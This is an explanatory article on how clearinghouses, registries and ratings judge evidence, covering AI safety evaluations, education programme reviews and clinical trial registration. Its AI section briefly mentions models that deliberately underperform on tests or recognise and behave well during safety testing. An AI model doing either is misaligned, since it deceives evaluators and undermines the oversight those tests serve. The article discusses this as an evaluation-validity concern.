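# Clearinghouses and ratings for AI safety evaluations: how they are made, what they change and how far they can be trusted

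## What evidence clearinghouses, registries and safety ratings do

AI developers, and sometimes outsiders, test AI systems for dangerous abilities and unwanted behaviour before and after release. A growing number of organisations then collect, record or grade the evidence from these tests, much as older bodies do with studies of school programmes and trials of medicines. Some judge the tests, while others judge the models, the companies that build them or the people who do the testing.

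An AI safety evaluation is a test or study of what an AI system can do, tends to do or can be made to do. *Safety by Measurement* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a review of the methods, distinguishes capability evaluations, which test the most a model can do, such as whether it can break into a computer network, from propensity evaluations, which record how it behaves by default. It adds control evaluations, which check whether a developer's protective measures still hold when the model works against them. Many evaluations are benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule that lets anyone compare systems. The benchmark MMLU, for example, consists of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. Developers usually report their results in a system card, a document describing the tests and safeguards of a model they release.

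### Why outsiders need help

A system card can run to many pages and still omit what a reader needs to check it. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that developers often give few details of how they reached their results, and the evaluators NPR interviewed said that no standards govern what such reports include. A journalist who reads that a model refused 98% of harmful requests cannot tell from that figure who wrote the requests or how hard anyone tried to get around the refusals.

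The time evaluators get also matters. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous biological abilities, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to evaluate the Astra model before release but got four. According to AEF-1, a voluntary standard for the conditions of independent evaluation, evaluators often need 20 business days or more. We know how long SecureBio had only because it filled in the standard's disclosure form.

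A test can prove that a model is able to do something dangerous, as Grey and Segerie point out, but even a long and careful test can't prove that it is unable to. Testers who see nothing dangerous may have tried the wrong prompts, or the model may have deliberately underperformed. Some models now also recognise when they are being tested.

The buyer of an AI system is like a car owner who cannot tell, even afterwards, whether a repair was necessary. Economists call such a purchase a credence good. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) applies the term to AI because consumers use benchmark scores as stand-ins for abilities they cannot assess. Regulators are not much better placed, since they too act on public scores, incident reports and press coverage. Companies that deploy AI have no reliable way to find independent assurance or judge its quality, according to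 Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, which bases this claim on conversations with such companies for an earlier article. Fathom campaigns for independent verification, so it has an interest in making this claim, but the claim fits the rest of the evidence.

### Five forms, and five things to rate

A clearinghouse is a body that collects studies on a question, judges their quality by published standards and publishes the verdicts. The usual model is the What Works Clearinghouse, which does this for research on education in the United States. A registry is a public list of studies, results or practitioners in a set form, with or without a judgment of quality. An index combines a party's scores on many single items, called indicators, into an overall grade. A leaderboard ranks AI systems by their results on benchmarks or by users' votes. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues,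 2026) defines an audit as third-party verification with access to non-public information.

A rating is any published grade, score or label that sums up such evidence, and some registries deliberately omit ratings. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) records failures by AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. It states that it does not support rankings of vendors, because public reports do not reveal how much each product is used. Twenty failures in a million tasks would be a far better record than five in a thousand, but the registry would show only the number of failures, not the number of tasks.

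What is being graded also matters. BetterBench grades benchmarks, which are evaluation methods, while the AI Safety Index grades companies. Other bodies check or record results. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), for example, tests models on data that their developers have not seen, as PYMNTS reported in *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. Singapore plans to accredit testing firms, as Roy Choudhury describes in *Singapore to certify private sector AI testing firms*. A high mark for one of these does not carry over to another. For example, a model can do badly on an excellent benchmark, and a company with a good safety policy can release a model that does not comply with it.

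### How a rating is made

A rater first decides what to cover. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) covers only safety frameworks, the published policies in which developers set out which dangers they test for and what they do when a model crosses a threshold. The paper favors depth over breadth, and contrasts this approach with the AI Safety Index, which has 33 indicators in six domains. The narrow scope lets a company see exactly which practice it lacks, but a company can score well while behaving badly in ways the rating doesn't cover.

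Raters next search for evidence, and their results depend heavily on where they look. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), an index with three levels of indicators, lists a data source for each item. Its sources for safety benchmarks are GitHub and Hugging Face, two sites where developers share code and models. For the results of red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), it uses system cards and the reports of government safety institutes. A rater who relies on system cards misses whatever the developers left out of them, and unpublished work, good or bad, isn't counted.

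Criteria let raters check a document for a broad quality such as "robustness", which two raters could otherwise interpret differently. The framework assessment is based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, translated into specific, measurable practices.

Scoring is then the point at which people disagree. A careful organisation has at least two raters score the same evidence separately and reports how often they reach the same verdict. The raw percentage flatters them, since even raters who guess will sometimes agree. The best-known correction is Cohen's kappa, for which *Measuring agreement among several raters* gives the formula

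κ = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

where Po is the agreement observed and Pe the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

Suppose two raters each pass 80% of items and agree on 80% of items. If they had assigned passes independently at random, they would both pass an item with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 and both fail it with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, so they would agree on 68% of items by chance. Kappa is the share of the remaining possible agreement that the raters reached, which is (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375. The 80% figure therefore makes their agreement look considerably better than it is once chance is taken into account.

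The correction for chance lowers kappa most when failures are rare. Two raters who each pass 95 of 100 items, and never fail the same item, still agree on 90. Their kappa is slightly below zero, which is appropriate if the reader cares about the failures. Kappa also depends on how chance is defined, so it is hard to interpret without that definition. *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics* lists several definitions. Under the simplest, in which each rater tosses a fair coin, Pe is 0.5 and the first pair of raters would get 0.6 instead of 0.375.

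The rater now has to combine the scores, and the choice of weights, which few readers notice, can change the ranking. For example, company A might score 90 for disclosure and 40 for testing, while company B scores 50 and 70. With equal weights, A wins by 65 to 60. If testing counts double, B wins by about 63 to 57. Both weightings are arithmetically valid, so the rater has to argue for one of them.

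Before publication, many raters show the draft to the rated party, which can correct errors and supply evidence that the search missed. This improves accuracy but also gives the rated party a chance to lobby for a better score, so readers have reason to ask which scores changed after the reply, and why. The published version is most useful when it includes the criteria and the evidence behind each score. Raters also have to keep revising their criteria, because models improve and tests become too easy. Grey and Segerie recall that in late 2024 the best models solved under 2% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and that a few months later OpenAI's o3 solved 25.2%. A rater who keeps the old criteria ends up testing for something everyone passes, but changing them means that new scores can't be compared with last year's.

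### How a rating changes behaviour

Ratings work most obviously by leading users to choose the better-rated product. Dave and colleagues write that scores reach users through the leaderboard itself and through news coverage of it, and they expect investors to follow as well. This only works if buyers see the rating, trust it more than a salesman's pitch and are able to switch. A company that has built its software around one model may be unable to switch, however the models are rated.

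Ratings can also influence the companies being rated, even if no customer looks at them. Executives dislike a public D, and engineers can use a list of missing practices as a to-do list. But a company can also raise its score without fixing the problem, and outsiders may not be able to tell the difference for some time.

The slowest route, and probably the most powerful, is for criteria that begin as one group's opinion to become the field's standard for good work. Grey and Segerie describe this in computer vision, where researchers treated first MNIST, a set of 70,000 handwritten digits, and then ImageNet, with 1.2 million images in 1,000 categories, as the next benchmark to beat. Law can speed this up. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them under standardised protocols, so whoever writes those protocols will in effect write part of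 the rule. For safety ratings in particular, the evidence on all three routes is still thin, and Dave and colleagues call the influence on funders and regulators only plausible.

### Four ways a rating can mislead

Selective reporting means choosing which results to publish based on how they came out. It misleads even when every published number is accurate. If a model's score varies between runs with a standard deviation of 2 points, a developer who runs the test ten times and publishes only the best score gains about 3 points on average without changing the model.

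Gaming means raising a rating without improving the quality the rater set out to measure. A crude way is to train a model on the test's questions. The presence of test questions or their answers in training data is called contamination, and it can also happen by accident. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the general principle that when people make a measure their target, it stops being a good measure.

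This can happen without anyone intending to cheat. Dave and colleagues built a simulation in which six AI providers divide their budgets between research, safety and product over 40 rounds, while 51 groups of consumers choose among them. The 13 benchmarks gave more weight to reasoning and coding than consumers' needs did, and late in a run they gave less weight to safety. Providers that learned to follow the scores moved away from what their customers needed. Keeping the benchmarks' questions private narrowed the gap between score and satisfaction on most benchmarks but widened it on a few. Dave and colleagues acknowledge that their modelling choices partly define the gap, so the result is a reason to look for the effect in real markets but doesn't prove that it occurs there.

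A rater has a conflict of interest when it could gain or lose from its own verdict. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, has disclosed that its access to unreleased models and free use of AI products give it a reason to stay on good terms with the companies, though it says it takes no other payment from them. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI*, published by Tech Policy Press, proposes one remedy, a common fund that would choose and pay the assessors so that no company hires its own.

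Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the quality it is meant to measure. If a model behaves well because it has recognised a safety test, the test has measured its ability to recognise tests rather than its safety. Construct validity can be poor even when everyone involved acts in good faith, and more careful scoring will not fix it.

### No official clearinghouse yet

By autumn 2026, no official clearinghouse appeared to be rating AI safety evaluations. Gold Eagle, the clearinghouse that the White House (2026) launched in July, collects reports of software vulnerabilities and coordinates their repair for cyber defence, but does not grade AI evaluations.

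The executive order behind Gold Eagle, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), separately provides for a classified benchmark of models' cyber abilities. The National Security Agency helps to set the benchmark and also decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a policy organisation, criticises this arrangement in *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026) for its lack of outside validation. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, objects that the government does not publish the results of its voluntary evaluations. Hospitals therefore cannot use the results of either kind of testing to choose a model.

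Governments have come closer to agreeing on what a good evaluation looks like. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* sets out the points of consensus in an international network of ten members, including the United States, the European Union and Japan. The members agree that evaluators should state their objective in advance, make their work repeatable in principle and report uncertainty. A clearinghouse could turn these points into criteria quite easily, but the network has not done so, and its members could not agree on how flexible a template for reports should be.

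The idea of a public institution for this work goes back at least to *Creating an AI Testbed for Government* (Huang, 2022), which proposed a federal facility to test the models that US agencies buy. FAS, which published that proposal, also published a memo titled *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* on 28 September 2026. The proposed clearinghouse would accredit and fund evaluators and assign auditors to audits, so even this plan, judging by its summary, is more about who does the testing than about grading the tests.

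## The What Works Clearinghouse and other ratings of social programmes

The US Department of Education set up the What Works Clearinghouse in 2002, soon after the No Child Left Behind Act called for evidence-based curricula in schools (Social Science Space, 2016). The Clearinghouse reviews and grades studies of education programmes so that school principals don't have to. Sellers describe hundreds of programmes as evidence-based, and a principal with money for one reading programme has no time to read dozens of studies.

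### From a study to a grade

The What Works Clearinghouse (2022) published the fifth version of its handbook of rules, which runs to more than 200 pages, in August 2022. Reviewers first check whether a study is eligible. According to the Clearinghouse, when they review a whole topic they follow a protocol that covers how to search the literature, which studies to review first, and which programmes, pupils and outcomes count.

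Reviewers then take an eligible study through four steps. They first check the outcome measure and look for confounding factors, meaning anything besides the programme that separates the two groups. If one school tries a new curriculum and one other school serves as the comparison, reviewers can't tell the curriculum's effect from the school's.

In the second step, reviewers check how pupils came to be in each group. In a randomised trial, researchers assign the programme at random, so both groups have roughly equal numbers of keen pupils and good teachers. In a quasi-experiment, researchers compare groups that formed in some other way, such as schools that bought the programme and schools that didn't. The schools that bought it may also have had more money or a more ambitious head teacher, either of which could raise scores.

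Randomisation protects a study only as long as the pupils stay in it. Attrition is the loss of people whom the researchers assigned to a group but could not include in the analysis. Suppose a tutoring scheme has no effect, and each group of 100 pupils has 50 who score 40 and 50 who score 60, so both groups average 50. If 20 of the weaker pupils leave the tutored group before the final test, the other 80 average 52.5, and the tutoring seems to have added 2.5 points.

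The third step therefore limits both the overall share of pupils lost and the difference in losses between the groups. The more pupils a study loses overall, the smaller that difference has to be. Reviewers apply a cautious or an optimistic version of the limits, depending on how closely they expect leaving to be related to scores. The federal review of programmes to prevent teenage pregnancy adopts the same standard (HHS Office of Population Affairs, 2023).

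A quasi-experiment, or a trial that has lost too many pupils, can still pass the fourth step, but only if it shows baseline equivalence. The What Works Clearinghouse defines this as the similarity of the groups at the start, particularly on characteristics that probably affect the outcome. For a reading programme, the obvious characteristic is how well the pupils could already read.

The What Works Clearinghouse gives each study it reviews one of three grades. A randomised trial with low attrition can meet its standards "without reservations". A quasi-experiment or a high-attrition trial can at best meet them "with reservations", and the rest fail. The grade doesn't depend on whether the programme worked, so a well-run trial that finds no effect can still get the top grade.

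Only now do the reviewers turn to the effect. They express it as an effect size, the difference between the groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, so a gain of 4 points on a test with a standard deviation of 10 is an effect of 0.4. They rate a programme separately for each outcome domain, and it can do well in one and badly in another. To combine several studies, the handbook includes a fixed-effects meta-analysis, a weighted average in which precise studies count for more:

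combined effect = Σ(w × d) / Σw, with w = 1 / SE²

Here d is a study's effect size and SE is its standard error, which measures how uncertain that effect is. A study with half the standard error of another gets four times the weight.

Strict entry rules leave few studies to combine. *What Does ‘Evidence-Based’ Mean?* (Sparks, 2024) reports that Jean Stockard, an emerita professor at the University of Oregon, found that half of the Clearinghouse's reports on programmes rested on a single study. Stockard also looked at Reading Mastery, a literacy programme with more than 120 studies, and found that reviews were more consistent and precise when they included evidence beyond randomised trials. Losing that consistency and precision is a real drawback of strict rules. But consistent results aren't necessarily correct, because a hundred quasi-experiments that all compare keen schools with reluctant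 ones will produce similar wrong results.

### Money that depends on the grade

Congress wrote evidence of this kind into law in the Every Student Succeeds Act, which has four tiers of evidence. American Institutes for Research's *Every Student Succeeds Act Evidence Criteria* (2019) matches these tiers with the Clearinghouse's grades. A trial that meets the standards without reservations counts as strong evidence, and a study that meets them with reservations as moderate. A quasi-experiment that fails to show baseline equivalence can still count as "promising". According to REL Midwest's *Aligning Evidence-based Clearinghouses with ESSA*, a programme in the lowest tier needs a well-specified account of how it is meant to work and an effort to study its effects that is under way or about to start.

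The Act also has requirements that the Clearinghouse's study grade doesn't cover. As REL Midwest explains, a well-run trial drops to the promising tier if it doesn't have a large sample from more than one site. A large sample has at least 350 students, or at least 50 groups of 10 or more. A well-run trial with 349 students therefore ranks below a quasi-experiment with 350, unless its developer can add students from another study of the same outcome.

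Other social programmes work in much the same way. *Opportunities and Challenges in Evidence-based Social Policy* (Supplee and Metz, 2015) describes how federal grant initiatives since 2010 have given priority to programmes with evidence that they work. *Clearinghouse Standards of Evidence on the Transparency, Openness, and Reproducibility* (Mayo-Wilson, Grant and Supplee, 2021) matches each of ten federal clearinghouses with a law or grant scheme. For example, the Prevention Services Clearinghouse, which rates services that aim to keep children out of foster care, is tied to the Family First Prevention Services Act. The 2021 paper puts the federal money that such ratings can influence in the billions of dollars.

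So a programme's developer has a lot to gain from a good grade. Mayo-Wilson and colleagues write that developers use the grades in their marketing and that researchers often design studies to meet the federal standards. The standards are partly meant to influence study design, since a researcher who wants the top grade has to randomise and keep track of the pupils. But researchers also have less reason to do anything the standards leave out.

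Organisations with a stake in the ratings have reason to dispute the criteria. NIFDI's *What is a Valid Scientific Study?* (2014) is a report on how the Clearinghouse selects studies. NIFDI is an institute that promotes a teaching method called Direct Instruction, so it isn't a neutral judge of the criteria, though it may be right about them.

### One programme, five verdicts

A grade that affects this much funding should be roughly the same whoever gives it. Mansi Wadhwa, Jingwen Zheng and Thomas Cook tested this in the *Review of Educational Research*. According to an EdCentral summary, they described the criteria of 12 education clearinghouses. Sparks reports that they compared the verdicts of 10 of these on nearly 1,360 programmes.

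They found that 83% of the programmes had a rating from only one clearinghouse. Of the roughly 230 programmes with several ratings, fewer than 80 had consistent ones, which is less than a third of that group and under 6% of all the programmes.

Five clearinghouses reached different verdicts on Peer-Assisted Learning Strategies, in which pupils tutor each other in reading and maths, and a principal could honestly quote any of them. One recommended the whole programme and another called it promising. Two others judged the subjects separately; one recommended the maths programme and the other found neither subject promising. The fifth judged the programme outcome by outcome and recommended it for some purposes but not for others.

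Some of this disagreement comes from asking different questions, since a verdict on maths and a verdict on the whole programme can both be right. Much of the rest comes from different criteria. All 12 clearinghouses prefer randomised trials, but they differ in how they judge whether a trial was done well enough for the top grade, and they differ more over quasi-experiments. *Research Clearinghouses and Standards of Evidence*, an earlier conference paper by Wadhwa, Zheng and Cook, found fairly uniform standards for trials and "tremendous variation" for quasi-experimental designs. Clearinghouses also disagree about how many pupils a study needs, which outcomes count and whether another team has to repeat the result. Many want a follow-up after a year, but some accept a shorter one, which matters because the effects of school programmes often fade.

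A programme with one well-run quasi-experiment and a good result after six months could therefore pass at one clearinghouse and fail at another without either making a mistake.

The clearinghouses agreed more often about which programmes don't work than about which do. Of the programmes with at least two matching verdicts, more than 80% had been judged ineffective, and fewer than 18% effective. One reason is that a programme has to meet every criterion to pass. If its only study is small and short, one clearinghouse will reject the programme for its small sample and another for its short follow-up, and the two will appear to agree.

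Chance agreement, which Cohen's kappa is designed to correct for, also explains much of the pattern. If two clearinghouses each rated 30% of programmes effective, independently and at random, they would agree that 9% were effective and 49% were ineffective. Ratings of "ineffective" would then make up 84% of their agreements, which is close to the real figure. The finding therefore doesn't prove that clearinghouses are better at recognising bad programmes than good ones.

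Evidence from another field is less clear about why ratings disagree. *Discrepancies in Ratings of Behavioral Healthcare Interventions Among Evidence-Based Program Resources Websites* compared websites that rate behavioural health treatments, and attributes their disagreements mainly to different criteria. Yet pairs of sites that shared more criteria for spotting biased studies agreed slightly less often (a correlation of −0.12), when one would expect the opposite if different criteria were the main cause. The number of studies that two sites had evaluated made no difference to how often they agreed, but sites that evaluated the same number may have evaluated different ones. The education research is better evidence because it compares how several sets of criteria rate the same programme.

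Buckley, Fishbein and Wollman (2025), in *AI-Augmented Clearinghouse to Facilitate Evidence-Based Decision-Making and Social Spending*, count up to 24 clearinghouses in the United States and Europe and take the small overlap between them as a sign that the volume of research requires that many. One of the affiliations on their paper is Blueprints for Healthy Youth Development, itself a clearinghouse. Their argument is a fair answer to complaints about duplication, but it doesn't help the principal with five verdicts. In a second article, Sparks (2024) reports that Jonathan Jacobson, the branch chief responsible for the What Works Clearinghouse, told Education Week that hoping for a single seal of approval was "not realistic".

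### What a top grade takes

The meaning of "evidence-based" varies even more in public health. For *How to Be an Informed Consumer of Evidence Ratings*, Bergum, Grigg and colleagues (2019) read the published criteria of six clearinghouses and invited each one's staff to correct errors. The table gives the requirements for the top and lowest grades on each scale.

| Clearinghouse | What the top grade requires | Lowest grade |
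|---|---|---|
| Best Evidence Encyclopedia | Two large studies, one of them randomised, or several smaller ones; 500 people in all and an average effect of at least 0.20 | No qualifying studies |
| The Community Guide | A systematic review that finds strong or sufficient evidence of benefit | Recommended against |
| Healthy Communities Institute | One study of peer-review quality with a statistically significant improvement | Good idea |
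| Rural Health Information Hub | A published review with positive results overall, for an approach tried in more than one place | Emerging |
| Social Programs That Work | Sizeable, lasting effects in two randomised trials or in one large trial at several sites | Suggestive tier |
| What Works for Health | Consistently favourable results in several robust studies | Evidence of ineffectiveness |

The Healthy Communities Institute accepts studies that compare the same people before and after a programme, with no control group. Children read better at the end of a school year than at the start under almost any programme, so a before-and-after study will make most reading programmes look good. Social Programs That Work would not accept such a study for any of its tiers. Both organisations have a top grade, and someone who sees only the grade can't tell which kind of evidence supports it.

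Only two of the six, The Community Guide and What Works for Health, give unfavourable ratings. Outside this group, the California Evidence-Based Clearinghouse (2026), which covers child welfare, has one grade for programmes whose evidence fails to show an effect and another for "concerning practice". Without such grades, a programme's absence from a list could mean either that reviewers found it ineffective or that nobody reviewed it.

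Bergum and colleagues have an interest in the comparison because they run What Works for Health, whose six-grade scale looks the most informative of the six scales compared. But the criteria are public, so anyone can check the comparison.

Even a good rating scale usually reports a programme's average effect, so a programme that helps strong readers a lot and weak readers not at all can earn the same grade as one that helps everybody a little. *Evidence Clearinghouses as Tools to Advance Health Equity* (Hirsch, Stevenson and Givens, 2023) examined 18 clearinghouses and found that 11 did not review whether a programme narrowed or widened gaps between groups.

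### What the reviewers don't check

Reviewers can apply these criteria only to the studies they find and the results that researchers chose to report. Mayo-Wilson and colleagues asked how far the ten federal clearinghouses guard against selective reporting. Two members of the team separately extracted the relevant text from manuals, review procedures and websites as they stood in October 2020, or when the clearinghouse stopped reviewing. They looked for open-science practices such as sharing data and registering a study before it begins, which is routine for trials of medicines.

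Seven of the ten considered at least one such practice and three considered none. The counts for the main practices were as follows.

| Practice | Clearinghouses that consider it, out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Repeating the result in a new sample | 6 |
| Making summary results public | 6 |
| Following a checklist for full reporting | 3 |
| Declaring conflicts of interest | 3 |
| Registering the study in advance | 2 |
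| Publishing the study's protocol | 1 |
| Registering the plan of analysis | 0 |
| Sharing data, computer code or materials | 0 |

Even these figures overstate how much the practices affect ratings. Of the two clearinghouses that consider registration, one only displays the registration number. The other, the Prevention Services Clearinghouse, gives registered studies priority only when a programme has more than 15 eligible studies. Repeating a study in a new sample was the only practice in the table that could change whether a programme counted as evidence-based.

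This matters because randomisation does not prevent selective reporting. Suppose researchers test a useless programme in a flawless trial and measure ten unrelated outcomes. Each has a 2.5% chance of showing a statistically significant benefit by luck, so the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.975¹⁰, or about 22%. If the researchers report only that outcome, reviewers see a well-run trial with a positive result, but a registered plan would show them the other nine outcomes.

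The way clearinghouses count successes can make matters worse. Four of the ten, including the What Works Clearinghouse, considered whether at least two studies had found a positive and statistically significant effect. A developer who pays for enough studies will eventually get two such results by luck. Counting can also miss a real benefit. If two studies each find an effect of 0.15 with a standard error of 0.10, neither result is significant, because significance requires an effect of about 0.20. Pooling them by the formula above gives the same effect with a standard error of 0.07, which is significant. Mayo-Wilson and colleagues therefore recommend searching for unpublished results and using meta-analysis instead of counting.

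They also suggest that clearinghouses could introduce open science in stages. A clearinghouse would first report whether a study was registered, then let registration affect the grade, and finally check the published results against the plan. This last stage is expensive. The requirement would apply only to studies that start after a set date, because older studies could not have complied. The proposal fits existing practice quite well. If a study's report doesn't mention a design requirement, clearinghouses already assume the study failed it, and they could treat registration the same way.

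Conflicts of interest are harder to deal with. A developer who commissions a study has a stake in the result, but a larger effect in such a study doesn't prove bias. Developers may train teachers better than a school district would, or may pay for large studies only of programmes that did well in small ones. If so, the programme really did work under those conditions. But developers may also choose a test that closely matches their own lessons, or leave a disappointing study unpublished, and then the published effect would be too large. Telling these explanations apart would require comparing developers' and independent studies of the same programme on the same kind of test, and knowing about any unpublished studies.

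The What Works Clearinghouse gives readers part of this information. It records whether developers took part in a study and whether they created the outcome measure. The federal clearinghouse for home visits to young families also names each study's funder. CrimeSolutions, which rates criminal justice programmes, uses the evaluator's independence as one criterion for choosing the three most rigorous studies, but only when a programme has more than three eligible studies.

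### When the money stops

Reviewing is slow, and nobody pays to read the results. Government agencies hosted ten of the 18 clearinghouses that Hirsch and colleagues examined. The law that founded a federal clearinghouse often defines which programmes it covers and which sources it uses. Government hosting gives a clearinghouse its authority, but it also lets a new administration close it.

The National Registry of Evidence-based Programs and Practices is the best-known registry to have closed. The Substance Abuse and Mental Health Services Administration, a federal health agency, ran it to rate programmes for mental health and addiction, and suspended it in 2018. Buckley and colleagues give two main reasons, concerns about its methods and changed priorities in the health department. Poor methods may justify closing a registry, or at least redoing its ratings, but a change of priorities has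 no bearing on whether the ratings were right. Outsiders can't easily tell which reason applies when the agency that pays for the registry also decides whether its methods are good enough.

The registry had closed to the public before Mayo-Wilson and colleagues began collecting data, so they could not include it in their study. But the Massachusetts Department of Elementary and Secondary Education still listed it as a searchable database on a page last updated in September 2023.

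Buckley and colleagues report that in February 2025 the Department of Education abruptly cancelled numerous contracts at the Institute of Education Sciences, the research agency that funds the What Works Clearinghouse. They also describe layoffs among the experienced federal staff who ran many of the clearinghouses. Contractors do much of the What Works Clearinghouse's work, including the 2022 handbook, which the American Institutes for Research prepared, so such cuts can stop reviews even while the website and the office remain. Before the cancellations, the Institute had been exploring "living" reviews, which reviewers update at short, fixed intervals as new studies appear.

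Buckley and colleagues warn that without fresh reviews, officials will go back to relying on marketing claims or outdated summaries. They have an interest in saying so, but outdated summaries are a clear danger. Three of the ten federal clearinghouses in the open-science study had stopped reviewing by 2020, and their ratings were still online. Privately run clearinghouses can close too. The RAND Corporation, a research organisation, archived its Promising Practices Network in 2014. Once a clearinghouse closes, its grades stay the same even if later trials find no effect.

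## Clinical trial registries and the reporting of results

Medical researchers routinely register a study before they run it, so anyone can compare what they planned to measure with what they published. Education clearinghouses rarely ask whether a study was registered, though education needs this check about as much as medicine does. Developers commission studies of their own school programmes, just as drug companies often pay for the trials of their own drugs.

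The main American registry is ClinicalTrials.gov, which opened in 2000. The National Library of Medicine runs it and reviews the quality of the entries but doesn't grade the trials.

### What researchers record, and when

Preregistration means publicly recording a study's plan before anyone knows the results. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) lists what a registry entry must contain: the trial's purpose and design, who can take part, where it runs, whether it is still recruiting, and its primary and secondary outcomes. The primary outcome is the measure the researchers will use to judge whether the treatment worked. A depression trial might register the change in patients' symptom scores after eight weeks as its primary outcome, and sleep and quality of life as secondary ones.

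A 2007 US law gives researchers 21 days after the first patient enrols to register a trial, and 12 months after the trial's primary completion date to post a summary of the results, according to *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities*. Medical journals have a stricter deadline for registration. *Results and Outcome Reporting In ClinicalTrials.gov, What Makes it Happen?* explains that since 2005 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors has made registration before the first patient enrols a condition of publication. But journals can enforce this rule only on articles submitted to them, so it doesn't affect trials that sponsors choose not to publish.

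The summary of results has a fixed form. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *FDA Sends Notices To More Than 2,200 Sponsors* (2026) lists tables for the number of participants at each stage, their characteristics at the start, the primary and secondary outcomes with any statistical tests, and harmful events.

To check whether researchers switched outcomes, a reader first looks at the date of the registry entry, because an entry written after the researchers saw the results can't show what they originally planned to measure. The reader then compares the primary outcome in the entry with the one in the article, including the time of measurement. If the depression trial's article leads with symptom scores after four weeks and doesn't mention the registered eight-week scores, the researchers have switched outcomes without saying so.

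An unpublished trial has no article to check, so the reader has to use the registry to list every trial of the drug that should have finished, then search for the results of each.

### What happened to 74 antidepressant trials

The best-known comparison of this kind uses a registry that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines in the United States, has long kept separately from ClinicalTrials.gov. A company must register with the FDA every trial it intends to use to support an application, state in advance how it will analyse the data, and later hand over the raw data. The FDA therefore knows about trials that are never published in a journal.

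*Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) used the FDA's reviews of 12 antidepressants approved between 1987 and 2004, which covered 74 trials with 12,564 patients. The team looked for a journal article on each trial, matching articles to trials by details such as dose, number of patients and lead investigator. If database searches found nothing, they asked the drug's manufacturer, and finally sent it a certified letter with a deadline. They counted a trial as unpublished only if none of these steps turned up an article.

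The FDA had judged each trial by the primary outcome in its original plan. Turner's team classed a trial as questionable when the FDA had found it neither positive nor clearly negative, for example because the drug failed on the primary outcome but did well on several secondary ones.

| FDA's verdict | Trials | Published in line with the verdict | Published as positive despite the verdict | Not published |
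|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Questionable | 12 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Negative | 24 | 3 | 5 | 16 |
| All | 74 | 40 | 11 | 23 |

Of the 51 published trials, 48 (94%) appeared successful, while the FDA's files had 38 successes in 74 trials (51%).

The 11 trials in the fourth column are cases of outcome switching. In each, the drug showed no significant benefit on the primary outcome, and the article presented a different, positive result as if it were the main one. Nine of the articles left out the original outcome, and two gave it little prominence.

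The drugs also looked stronger than they were. The average effect size was 0.41 in the journals, about a third higher than the 0.31 in the FDA's data, and the increase for individual drugs ranged from 11% to 69%. Using the FDA's figures for only the published trials gives an average of 0.37. Leaving out the unpublished trials therefore seems to account for about 0.06 of the exaggeration, and the way the journals reported the other trials for about 0.04.

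All 12 drugs still beat a placebo when Turner and colleagues pooled the FDA's data, and one trial without a significant result doesn't show that a drug fails. The team excluded articles that covered several trials at once, so it probably counted some trials as unpublished that had appeared in such an article. It also relied partly on its own judgment to decide whether an article "conveyed a positive outcome". The team couldn't tell whether companies had withheld bad results or journals had rejected them, but the distortion is the same either way for a doctor choosing a treatment.

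### Heart trials before and after registration

If researchers switch outcomes because nobody can see the original plan, successes should become rarer once the plan is public. Kaplan and Irvin looked for this decline in 55 large trials that the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, a US government funder, supported between 1970 and 2012. Each trial tested a drug or dietary supplement against cardiovascular disease and cost more than $500,000 a year.

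Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) showed a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) published from 2000 onwards. All of the later trials, but none of the earlier ones, had been registered before publication.

In 12 of the 25 later trials, the treatment had a significant positive effect on a cardiovascular measure other than the primary outcome. If the researchers had been free to choose their primary outcome afterwards, between 12 and 14 trials (48% to 56%) could have been reported as successes, depending on whether the 12 include the two that succeeded on their actual primary outcome. This is almost the same share as before 2000.

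Even so, Kaplan and Irvin say they can't show that registration caused the fall. All the later trials registered and none of the earlier ones did, so the comparison can't separate the effect of registration from that of anything else that changed around 2000. They could rule out some explanations, such as tougher comparison treatments, because the share of trials that used a placebo barely changed (60% before, 64% after). But ordinary heart care had improved, which leaves a new treatment less to add. The funder had also become directly involved in nearly 80% of the trials, and journals had begun to ask for fuller reports.

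Another problem is that 18 of the 25 later trials had received their first funding before 2000, when ClinicalTrials.gov did not yet exist. Many probably registered after enrolling patients. Registration could still have stopped these researchers from changing the outcome at publication, but it can't have influenced how they designed the trial.

*Registration, results reporting, and publication bias of clinical trials supporting FDA approval* provides a second comparison, of psychiatric drug trials before and after the 2007 law. It covers trials behind approvals from 2005 to 2014. Among the 101 trials that the law didn't cover, 64% were on ClinicalTrials.gov and 10% had posted results there. Among the 41 it did cover, both figures were 100%. Before the law, 17 of the 29 trials without a positive result had either gone unpublished or appeared with a misleading interpretation. Afterwards, this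 was true of 1 of 6 such trials. The change is in the same direction as in the heart trials, but six trials are far too few to settle the matter, and companies seeking approval have unusually strong reasons to obey the FDA.

### Checking articles against the registry

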